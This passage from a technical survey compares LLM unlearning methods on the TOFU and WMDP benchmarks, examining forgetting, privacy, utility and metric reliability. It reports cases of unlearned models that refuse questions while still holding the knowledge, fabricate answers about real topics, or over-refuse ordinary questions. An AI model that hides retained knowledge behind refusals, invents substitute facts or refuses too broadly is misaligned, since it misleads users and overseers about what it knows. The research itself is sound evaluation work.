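| IdkDPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

All three methods pass the forget-quality test, so the gap in the last column matters more than the differences in the first. TOFU's two scores do not reflect this gap because neither measures what the model writes about the forgotten authors. An NPO model can therefore pass both while answering most questions about those authors with nonsense.

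The result for IdkDPO depends on tuning. On the 5 percent split, Mekala and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.18 after searching for good settings. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used published settings where it could, and reported about 10⁻¹³ for DPO on the same split with a model of the same size.

AltPO also has to lower the probability of the true answer. When Mekala and colleagues kept the invented answers but dropped the loss term that does this, forget quality fell to about 10⁻¹². Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented answers, which they consider close to the Harry Potter method, did even worse. A model can learn a new answer without losing the old one, which fits the multiple-choice results on Harry Potter.

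Training on several invented answers to each question stops the model from learning a single false one. With one invented answer per question, its average confidence in its answers about the forgotten authors was 0.87, close to the retrained model's 0.89. It fell to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. Invented answers from a base Llama-2 model that had never seen TOFU worked about as well as those from the model being unlearned, and using them avoids the risk that the original model will include true facts in its invented answers.

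### Writing like a novice

Gandikota and colleagues designed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) mainly for hazardous knowledge. It uses the model's own idea of how an expert and a novice would write. The original model reads a passage from the forget set three times: once plain, once after a prompt saying that an expert in the subject wrote it (c₋), and once after a prompt saying that a novice did (c₊). The target probability for each next token x_t is

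$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+)}{P(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where every probability also depends on the preceding text and η sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of 0.5 on the plain reading. The technical term has a probability of 0.6 for the expert and 0.2 for the novice, and the vague word has 0.4 and 0.8. With η at 1, the technical term's target falls to 0.14 and the vague word's rises to 0.86. ELM trains small adapters in the early layers to match these targets, with a second loss to preserve predictions on retained text. For smaller models, a third loss trains the model on fluent continuations generated from the same targets.

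| | Zephyr-7B: original | RMU | ELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (%) | 64.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 71.3 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (%) | 44.3 | 27.3 | 27.2 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Perplexity of answers on hazardous topics | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

RMU and ELM perform about equally on the multiple-choice tests with Zephyr, the model for which RMU's developers chose their settings. ELM has a clear advantage on Llama, but part of it may come from RMU's sensitivity to tuning.

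The last row is meant to measure fluency by how predictable the text is to another model. ELM scores better on Zephyr, and RMU scores better on Llama. Mekala and colleagues found that this kind of score can rate repetitive nonsense as highly predictable, so a low value is weak evidence of good writing. ELM's answers can also be fluent without making much sense. When asked how two virus families differ, one model replied, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant," and then called the subject too dangerous to pursue.

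Some evidence suggests that ELM changes more than the model's wording. Simple classifiers trained on Zephyr's internal activations after ELM did little better than chance at recovering the right answers to the WMDP questions. Gandikota and colleagues also applied ELM to Harry Potter, where it lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 66.4 to 38.3 percent. This test measures knowledge of the series, so it doesn't show whether the model would still copy passages.

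### Turning documents into questions

IDK, IdkDPO, IDK+AP and AltPO all train on questions, so they are easy to use on TOFU, which consists of questions and answers. They are harder to apply to the WMDP forget set because it consists of papers and other documents, which have no obvious place for a response such as "I don't know".

| Method | Made for | Replacement | Needs questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
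| Harry Potter method | Copyrighted text | Generic continuation | No |
| IDK, IdkDPO, IDK+AP | Personal data | Refusal | Yes |
| AltPO | Personal data | Invented facts | Yes |
| ELM | Hazardous knowledge | A novice's continuation | No |

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* accordingly marks IDK and DPO as not applicable to WMDP. The obstacle is only practical, however, since Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o in their benchmark study to rewrite the biology documents as question-answer pairs, then ran DPO and IDK+AP on them.

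The conversion trains the model to refuse only the questions someone thought to ask, so anything the rewriting misses gets no direct training. DPO also leaves the developer with a file of hazardous questions and their answers, whereas plain IDK needs only the questions.

On WMDP, IDK+AP preserved less utility than DPO, the reverse of the result on real people. Fan and colleagues suggest that IDK+AP's loss is too strict because it directly maximizes the probability of a refusal, while DPO only raises that probability relative to the original answer's. They tested this by running DPO briefly before IDK+AP, and the model kept more of its utility while still forgetting.

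### Refusals with and without removal

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with IDK+AP often refused open questions from WMDP biology but answered many of the same questions correctly as multiple choice. They then tried removing the knowledge with RMU before training the model to refuse. They tested whether refusals were stable by asking a mild follow-up question after each one.

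| Share of questions (%) | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

ReVa works like RMU, but its target is a direction in the activations that accompanies refusals, not a random vector. Its developers extracted this direction from 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused. In their tests, ReVa made refusals more stable, although the model still rarely chose "I don't know" when it was a multiple-choice option.

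Liao and colleagues try to teach the model which questions to refuse and why. In their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), a DeepSeek reasoning model receives each forget item and a description of the material to remove. It explains why the request falls within that description, then writes a refusal that offers an alternative. The target model trains on both the explanation and the refusal, while a GradDiff loss makes it less likely to produce the original text.

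On all three benchmarks, a DeepSeek model scored TRU's answers from 0 to 10. On WMDP biology, TRU averaged 7.0 for handling forbidden questions and 4.2 for ordinary ones. Without the written reasoning, the score for forbidden questions rose to 9.0, but the score for ordinary ones fell to 2.9 because the model refused too broadly. The description of what to remove also had to be precise. Widening it on TOFU from author profiles to "personal information" made the model start refusing questions that merely hinted at something personal.

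These scores are better evidence of good refusals than of forgetting, because responses earn higher scores for a clear explanation and a helpful alternative. The scale is also questionable, since the original model averaged 4.2 on ordinary questions and the RMU model 6.5, which would mean that unlearning greatly improved general ability. DeepSeek's models both wrote the training examples and graded the results.

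### Which replacement suits which request

For personal data, refusing and giving a different answer both have drawbacks. If a model guesses when asked about any obscure person except one, its refusal to answer questions about her suggests that someone asked for her data to be erased. The refusal would reveal much less if the model also declined to answer questions about people who were not in its training data.

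An invented answer hides the deletion better than a refusal but may spread falsehoods about a real person. Even a model that faithfully imitates a retrained one has this problem. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the TOFU retrained model's answers about the forgotten authors, it judged 74 percent of them to be hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues warn that other people may believe such answers, and that the person may have to reveal the truth to correct them. They also see a risk of lawsuits and recommend that models express ignorance. Gu and colleagues go further and count any fabricated substitute as dishonest, while Mekala and colleagues let the developer choose between refusing and inventing. For a real person seeking privacy, a refusal seems less harmful, although it departs from the standard of behaving like a retrained model.

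Made-up answers are less of a problem for novels than for personal data. Nobody is harmed if the model invents a friend for Harry Potter, and a publisher worried about copying may be just as satisfied with a refusal as with a made-up answer. News articles are closer to personal data, because a made-up answer could misstate what a real person did.

Developers usually have no reason to hide that they removed hazardous knowledge. Honest users who get a refusal also know to look elsewhere, whereas an invented answer could mislead them. Gu and colleagues give the example of an RMU model that made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A refusal may be enough when the developer controls access to the model and has other safeguards. It is much weaker protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then retrain the model to answer and recover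 any knowledge that the refusal training left in place.

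## Eight methods on fictitious personal data, and two opposite rankings

Most published comparisons of unlearning methods come from papers that propose a new method and run older ones as baselines, often with less tuning. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tried to treat every method alike in *OpenUnlearning*. They ran eight methods on the TOFU benchmark with a software package they built, which the three RMU studies on TOFU also used. They had some stake in the outcome, since three of the seven authors had helped create TOFU and two had helped create AltPO.

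Each of the eight methods received scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO ranks first and GradDiff last when the total includes all three scores. Without the privacy score, GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO sixth.

### The set-up and the three scores

Each method started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on all 200 invented authors and had to make it forget 20 of them (the 10 percent split). Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is meant to be better.

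The forgetting score, which Dorna and colleagues label "memorization", combines four measures of what the model still has of the answers. One is extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer y the model must see before it can produce the rest exactly:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\,\min\{k : \text{the model completes } y \text{ from its first } k \text{ tokens}\}$$

A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest has an extraction strength of 0.75, and one that needs the first 18 has an extraction strength of 0.1. Exact memorization is the same as Jang and colleagues' memorization accuracy. The other two measures are the probability of a reworded correct answer and a version of the truth ratio rescaled so that 0.5 means no preference between the right answer and a wrong one. Dorna and colleagues subtract each measure from 1 and take the harmonic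 mean of the results.

The privacy score uses four membership inference tests to distinguish the forget set from questions about newly invented authors, and measures how close each test's AUC is to its AUC on the retrained model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reuses these tests and adapts MUSE's privacy-leakage formula. Each score is 1 minus the size of the leakage, with a minimum of 0, so a leakage of +20 or −20 percent gives 0.8.

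Utility combines TOFU's own utility measure with a gibberish detector's output on the model's answers about the forgotten authors. The starting model's utility is set to 1.

### One set of models, two rankings

The first version of *OpenUnlearning*, from June 2025, gives both rankings for the same eight models:

| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Total, all three | Total without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
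| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
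| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Both totals are harmonic means. For GradDiff, with and without the privacy score, they are

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97} + \frac{1}{0.003} + \frac{1}{0.79}} = \frac{3}{1.03 + 333.3 + 1.27} \approx 0.009, \qquad \frac{2}{1.03 + 1.27} \approx 0.87$$

and for SimNPO they are

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.32} + \frac{1}{0.63} + \frac{1}{1.00}} = \frac{3}{3.125 + 1.587 + 1} \approx 0.53, \qquad \frac{2}{3.125 + 1} \approx 0.49$$

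The privacy term makes up more than 99 percent of the denominator in GradDiff's total score, so its forgetting and utility scores hardly affect the total. They also have little effect for AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO, though the imbalance is less extreme. A privacy score of 0.06 limits the total to 0.16 even if forgetting and utility are perfect. The order of those three methods in the full ranking therefore means very little.

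The size of the reversal therefore depends partly on the choice of average. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, SimNPO would still lead, at 0.65, but GradDiff would come second, at 0.59. Dorna and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean because a method then has to do reasonably well on all three. That seems right for privacy, since a model's good English does not help someone whose deletion request an attacker can easily detect.

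### Why more forgetting is not better here

The retrained model never saw the 20 authors, but its forgetting score is only 0.31 because it can predict part of the correct answers from the wording of the questions and ordinary grammar. A model that scores well above 0.31 does worse on those answers than one that never saw the authors. GradDiff's score of 0.97 is evidence of over-unlearning, and its privacy score confirms it.

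The total without privacy counts that excess as success. On this total, the retrained model, which is the ideal for deletion, scores 0.47 and ranks behind six of the eight methods, so the ranking can't be a good guide to deletion. (Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but that is the three-score total. Without privacy, its remaining scores of 0.31 and 0.99 give 0.47.)

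Adding the privacy score helps but doesn't remove the problem. A model with perfect privacy and utility and a forgetting score of 0.6 would have a total of 0.82, well above the retrained model's 0.58. Ranking the methods by how close their forgetting scores come to 0.31 would be simpler, and would put SimNPO first, with 0.32, and GradDiff last.

Four methods (AltPO, NPO, IdkDPO and GradDiff) left the model with a lower privacy score than it had before unlearning, so by this measure they would make a person who asked for deletion worse off.

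*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) still uses the ranking without privacy. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of the package's forgetting and utility scores for TOFU. A high score could mean either that a method forgets selectively or that it over-unlearns without losing much utility.

### What the tuning aimed at

Dorna and colleagues say they allowed 27 tuning trials for each method. The settings they list give 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. These differences are small and matter much less than the choice of what to tune for.

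They chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, leaving out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model. This choice is realistic, but it means they selected models for one ranking and then judged them by the other. If a method could forget far more than the retrained model without losing much utility, the tuning would favor settings that did so, and the privacy score would then penalize them. SimNPO may have ended up near the retrained model only because none of its 24 combinations of settings forgot much more without losing utility.

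*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a single method, ROSU, which searches for changes to the weights that raise the forget loss while leaving the retain loss roughly unchanged. A radius setting controls how far it searches. Using the same selection procedure, which ignores the privacy score, Cai, Choi and colleagues chose a radius of 0.40, where the total without privacy was 0.52 and the privacy score was 0.74. At a radius of 0.20, the total without privacy was only 0.03 lower, at 0.49, and the privacy score was 1.00.

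The effect on the older methods may be much larger. Lee, Kim and Jo ran the same eight methods on the same split, also with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but counted privacy when they chose the settings. The table gives each method's privacy score, followed by the total of its three scores.

| Privacy / total | Dorna and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|---|
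| Privacy counted in tuning? | No | No | Yes |
| AltPO | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.75 |
| SimNPO | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| IdkDPO | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 / 0.009 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
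| IdkNLL | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

NPO's privacy score rose from 0.06 to 0.88 and GradDiff's from 0.003 to 0.79. Their low places in the first ranking evidently reflected the chosen settings more than what the two losses can do. RMU fell from second to sixth.

Selection does not explain everything in the last column. If both groups had chosen from the same set of runs, counting privacy in the choice could not have lowered a method's three-score total, yet UNDIAL's fell from 0.42 to 0.09. The two groups must have searched different settings or calculated some scores differently, so the privacy scores are a safer comparison than the totals. I'd guess most of the improvement for NPO and GradDiff still comes from selection, but nobody has applied both selection rules to the same published set of runs.

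Lee, Kim and Jo show how well a method can do when someone uses a retrained model to pick the settings, whereas Dorna and colleagues show what happens when a developer has no such model, as is normally the case. Dorna and colleagues suggest that developers need a way to detect when a model has returned to its "default" state and stop there, but they do not offer one.

Small gaps in these tables mean little. Cai and colleagues used the same package, model size, split and selection rule as Dorna and colleagues, but RMU scored higher than SimNPO, 0.54 to 0.49. When Dorna and colleagues published at NeurIPS later in 2025, the package had grown from 9 algorithms to 13. They still ranked SimNPO first in their conference slides, but they warned that the ranking is highly variable and depends heavily on tuning.

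### Testing the metrics themselves

A ranking is reliable only if its metrics are, so Dorna and colleagues also tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 models on data that included the 20 authors and 30 on data that did not. They varied the texts so that a metric's success could not depend on the format alone. Some models in the first group learned about the authors from reworded answers or from biographies, while some in the second trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities.

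A metric's faithfulness is its AUC for telling the two groups of models apart, so guessing would give 0.5.

They then measured how each metric changed after two interventions on about 400 unlearned models. The first was quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, here in 4 bits. Quantization adds no information, so if a knowledge score rises afterwards, the metric must have missed some knowledge before. Stability is the score before quantization divided by the score after, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 0.5. The second intervention was one pass of training on the forget set. Both the unlearned and the retrained model will learn something from it, so stability here is the retrained model's gain divided by the unlearned model's, with a maximum of 1. They left out models that had lost more than 20 percent of their utility, and models that did not count as unlearned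 on the metric being tested.

| | Faithfulness | Stability, compression | Stability, relearning | Overall | Overall, Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
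| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength was the most reliable overall. The truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, was the best at separating the two groups but did badly after relearning. Word overlap, which underlies many of the results on editing and refusal, was mediocre in both respects. Membership tests separated the groups well but were unstable, and Dorna and colleagues caution against relying on them alone.

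That last finding is awkward, because membership tests determine the privacy score and the privacy score determines the ranking. It also seems to depend on how stability is defined. Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the exercise on 150 unlearned models with a formula that penalizes a metric for moving in either direction:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

where m and m′ are the metric before and after compression. They objected that the original formula ignores drops, which can happen simply because compression makes a model write worse. With their formula, the loss-based membership test scored 0.94 for compression instead of 0.48.

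The formula accounts for only part of that change, since a rise that scores 0.48 under the old formula scores 0.65 under the new one. The rest must come from the models. Dorna and colleagues tested compression only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where compression undoes the most unlearning. The ranking uses membership results scaled against a retrained model. When Lee, Kim and Jo scaled the results this way, stability under compression was between 0.64 and 0.72. The privacy score is therefore usable but less stable than extraction strength.

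Extraction strength has a different limitation, which Dorna and colleagues acknowledge. It does not guard against over-unlearning, so a model that produces gibberish can get an excellent score.

### A score from inside the model

Lee, Kim and Jo also propose a metric of their own, the Unlearning Depth Score, which tests whether the model's internal activations still carry a fact. It uses the original fine-tuned model as a reader:

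1. Run the original model on a question and its answer, but replace its activations at one layer with the retrained model's, at the positions where it predicts the key words.
2. Record how far the log-probability of those words falls. This drop, Δ_ret, shows how much the original model carries at that layer that the retrained one lacks.
3. Repeat with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ_unl.
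4. Divide Δ_unl by Δ_ret, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average over the layers, giving more weight to those with a larger Δ_ret.

For one invented author, the key words were "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability of those words by 1.30, and activations from a model unlearned with IdkDPO lowered it by 0.30, so unlearning had erased about 23 percent of the knowledge in that layer. The score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler method, which decodes each layer's activations directly into words, gave a score of 0.80, apparently because unlearning had changed how the model encodes the fact without removing it.

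The depth score separated the two groups of models with a faithfulness of 0.97 and scored 0.95 overall, the best of 20 metrics. Its inventors ran this test, and only on TOFU. Adding depth to the privacy score moved SimNPO ahead of NPO, because the selected SimNPO model had a depth of 0.74 and the NPO model 0.62. The GradDiff model had a depth of 0.52, so it still retained about half of the knowledge internally despite a fairly good privacy score.

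In one model trained with IdkNLL to say "I don't know", depth was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other details, which means the training had left nearly all of those details in place.

Developers can also skip the steps that need a retrained model and average Δ_unl instead. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). The average would help a developer choose between methods, but not decide when to stop unlearning, because without the retrained model the scale has no fixed upper point. Even the full score is capped at 1 and cannot show over-unlearning.

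### Other reasons why studies disagree

Two papers that report results for NPO may have used different loss functions. Dorna and colleagues found that researchers had implemented NPO with one formulation for TOFU and another for MUSE. RMU had an implementation only for WMDP, and UNDIAL had none for any of the three benchmarks, so anyone who wanted to compare them on a benchmark without an implementation had to write one. A shared package removes this source of disagreement among the groups that use it.

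Dorna and colleagues' numbers are hard to compare with older ones. The team replaced TOFU's original models with newer Llama models, partly because users had run into quality and tokenization problems. They also tested with reworded questions, since TOFU's own tests reuse questions from training and may overstate what a model knows.

Model size and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) also matter. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tested RMU on the 10 percent split with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and reports a forgetting score of 0.79 with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and 0.84 with Sophia. Dorna and colleagues reported 0.47 for the smaller model. For SimNPO, *Spectral Unlearning* reports 0.40, not far from Dorna and colleagues' 0.32.

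RMU does not always forget more in larger models. On the 1 percent split, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports forgetting scores for RMU of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02 on models with one, three and eight billion parameters. These studies use different splits and settings, so they don't isolate the effect of model size, but their results suggest that RMU's second place on a one-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a larger one.

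Thaker and colleagues call unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress" in the title of a 2025 position paper. Dorna and colleagues cite the paper and accept much of its criticism. They write that the set-ups may not reflect how models learn or unlearn, and that the division into a forget set and a retain set needs more scrutiny. On TOFU, for example, a method receives a retain set in the same format as the forget set, about the same kind of people. A company that gets a deletion request from a real person would have to assemble a comparable retain set itself, without knowing everything the model had learned about her.

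Dorna and colleagues ranked the eight methods only on TOFU, although their package also runs MUSE and WMDP. SimNPO's first place therefore applies only to short answers about 20 invented people, which the model had learned in its last stage of training.

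## Twelve methods on hazardous knowledge, by multiple choice and by free answer

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, first posted by Fan and colleagues in October 2025, is the hazardous-knowledge comparison closest in breadth to the TOFU ranking. It tests twelve methods on the biology part of WMDP and scores each model on both multiple-choice and written answers. The two scores often differ. NPO and SimNPO get nearly perfect unlearning scores on written answers, but mostly because the models can no longer write an answer.

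### The twelve methods

| Family | Methods | What unlearning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Predictions on the forget text move away from the original model's |
| Representation misalignment | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR | Internal activations on the forget text no longer match the original's |
| Rejection-based | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | The model learns a refusal or a novice's answer |

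Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, resembles RMU but turns activations away from their original direction instead of pushing them toward a random point. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, RMU+LAT and TAR add safeguards against someone restoring the knowledge later. Members of the team helped develop SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM, so they had a stake in the divergence-driven family, which did not outperform the others.

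All the methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology texts to forget and Wikitext to retain. Training lasted 125 steps of four texts each. Fan and colleagues tuned NPO, SimNPO, DPO and IDK+AP themselves but took most settings for RMU and several other methods from an earlier benchmark. RMU is very sensitive to its settings, so its scores here may not reflect its best performance.

For multiple choice, the study used the standard WMDP test, which has 1,273 biology questions by Pan and Wang's count. According to the study's survey of earlier work, none of the papers that introduced the twelve methods had used free answers to measure forgetting on WMDP.

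### Scoring a written answer

The free-answer measure is the entailment score, which Yuan and colleagues had introduced to unlearning for the invented authors in TOFU. It relies on a separate language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The judge reads the unlearned model's answer and the correct answer, then labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The score is the share of pairs with the first label:

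$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) = \text{entailment}\big]$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and N is the number of questions. If 70 of the model's 100 answers imply the correct one, it scores 0.70. A lower score is meant to be better on material the model was supposed to forget.

The score avoids a weakness of word overlap, which can give a wrong answer credit for repeating words from the question. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model was asked to name an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. It repeated the place and date but gave the wrong name, and the judge labels this answer a contradiction.

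Fan and colleagues adapted the test to WMDP by adding two worked examples of the expected answer form, such as "C. tiger", to the prompt. The model also sees the four options, so its answer is less free than the test's name suggests. It has to write out one of the options rather than recall a fact unaided.

| | Entailment score on WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 |
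| NPO | 0.02 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 |
| RMU | 0.16 |
| DPO | 0.24 |
| ELM | 0.38 |

The original model's score is close to its multiple-choice accuracy, which Gandikota and colleagues measured at 71.3 percent, so the judge seems to work about as intended when a model writes in the expected form.

A model that knew nothing but followed the format could copy one of the visible options at random and score about 0.25. Scores of 0.00 and 0.02 are far below that. A model can score this low by consistently choosing wrong options, by refusing, or by writing something that is not an answer, and the entailment score does not distinguish between these. For NPO, Fan and colleagues' other evidence points to text that is not an answer.

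### What happens to the four options

One WMDP question, whose correct answer is B, asks about a risk in synthesizing the genomes of RNA viruses. The original model picked B and also wrote out that answer. After unlearning with either NPO or RMU, the model picked D, so the standard multiple-choice test counts both methods as equally successful. But when asked for a written answer, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", and the RMU model wrote a string of ordinary English words that did not answer the question. RMU's output on hazardous topics is therefore also poor, though less broken than NPO's in this example.

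To find out how the two methods reach similar accuracy, Fan and colleagues looked at the logits, the scores behind a model's probabilities. They compared the logits for A, B, C and D with those for the model's four highest-ranked tokens across the whole WMDP test.

NPO pushed the logits of all four answer letters close to zero and made them almost equal. The model's top-ranked tokens were meaningless fragments, with logits much higher than the letters' and above those of the original model. RMU kept the letters' logits in roughly the original range but changed their order.

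Invented numbers show why multiple-choice scoring misses the difference:

| Logits | A | B (correct) | C | D | Nonsense token | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 24 | 19 | 18 | 2 | B |
| After NPO | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 40 | D |
| After RMU | 19 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 2 | D |

The test compares only the probabilities of the four letters. In the NPO row, D counts as the answer with 28 percent of the letters' combined probability. Its probability over the full vocabulary is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the model will produce the nonsense token when it writes freely. In the RMU row, the model would write D.

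*Leak@k* (2025) tested a different model, Zephyr-7B, on WMDP biology questions with a fifth option, E, for not knowing the answer. The original model chose E on 12.4 percent of questions, the RMU model on 62.5 percent and the NPO model on about 94 percent. The paper interprets NPO's result as over-forgetting, because the model avoids all four real options. The result could also reflect a preference for the letter E itself. A control with an ordinary wrong answer as option E would help distinguish these explanations.

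The same paper also removed the answer options and had a language model judge the responses. The NPO model produced gibberish that revealed nothing, so a developer who looked only at the leakage score would rate it as perfectly safe even though it was broken.

*Leak@k* considers entailment less suitable for WMDP than for TOFU, because answers about biology are open-ended and often involve reasoning. It also points to the opposite error, in which a model picks the wrong letter but reveals hazardous information in its explanation, and a score based on letters alone counts that as forgetting.

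### Utility when the model has to write

Fan and colleagues also tested general ability in both formats. Their multiple-choice score averages MMLU, MathQA (mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Their free-answer score averages IFEval (following instructions such as a word limit) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

By their account, NPO and RMU preserve similar multiple-choice utility, but NPO does much worse on the written tasks. The first half of that is hard to square with their own MMLU results:

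| | WMDP biology accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28 | 46 |
| RMU | 27 | 60 |

Gandikota and colleagues measured the original model at 63.7 percent on MMLU. Relative to that baseline, NPO removed nearly half of the margin above chance and RMU about a tenth. MMLU alone would thus have shown much of NPO's damage, but averaging it with the other two tests apparently hid some of the gap.

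TruthfulQA is a particularly weak addition. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model fine-tuned on the answer options alone picked the right one 83 percent of the time on a revised version of the test. A model can therefore score well without understanding the question, though this does not prove that Llama uses the same clues in the options.

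Protecting a model against tampering also lowered its performance on the written tasks. TAR, which builds on RMU to add this protection, did markedly worse on them than RMU. NPO+IRM uses GSM8K data during unlearning, so its GSM8K score is not an independent check on general ability.

### The overall order

Fan and colleagues then averaged the scores from the two formats, separately for forgetting and utility, and considered both averages together. Representation-misalignment methods generally did best, followed by rejection-based methods and then divergence-driven ones. RMU, a representation-misalignment method, had the best balance of forgetting and utility overall. DPO was the best rejection-based method, and SimNPO was the best divergence-driven one. SimNPO's result only partly matches the TOFU ranking by Dorna and colleagues, where it also beat NPO and GradDiff but came first overall.

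A method can still get a better forgetting average by producing broken output. Lower is better, and NPO averages 0.15 (accuracy 0.28, entailment score 0.02), while RMU averages about 0.22 (0.27 and 0.16). RMU ranks above NPO only because the comparison also includes utility.

A better forgetting score would give no credit for unreadable answers. Liao and colleagues take this approach by having a language model judge responses on six aspects, including readability and logic. This again requires trusting an automatic judge, a problem Fan and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. They used three judges in the published version but no human evaluation.

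The methods' ranking is also based on one hazard domain and mainly on one model, with a check on Qwen2.5-14B. Results for cybersecurity could differ, since it involves writing code as well as recalling facts. The ranking describes models that nobody has tampered with, and Fan and colleagues found that further training reverses parts of the ranking.

### Refusals and the missing option

The rejection-based methods looked clearly worse than the others on multiple choice, which Fan and colleagues think is one reason researchers have neglected them. A standard WMDP question has no option for refusing, so the test doesn't measure the refusals these methods teach. A model that would have answered "I can't help with that" is still scored on which of the four letters it favors, and that may be the correct one.

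On free answers, the family's scores range from 0.07 for IDK+AP to 0.38 for ELM. The study's text describes DPO as the best of the three on this measure, but its published scores show IDK+AP doing much better. DPO has a stronger case on utility, since its IFEval and GSM8K results stayed close to the original model's, although its MMLU accuracy was not clearly better than that of the divergence-driven methods.

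Free-answer scoring favors refusal training because a refusal never implies the correct answer. IDK+AP's score of 0.07 is therefore good evidence that the model declines to answer, but weak evidence that it has lost the knowledge. Multiple choice is a harder test of removal for these methods, though an unfair test of their behavior.

### Accuracy near 25 percent is harder to interpret than it looks

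A model without hazardous knowledge could still score above the 25 percent expected from random guessing on WMDP. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology questions. A score of 27 percent may therefore mean that unlearning has disrupted the model's ability to use clues such as option length, as well as its knowledge of biology.

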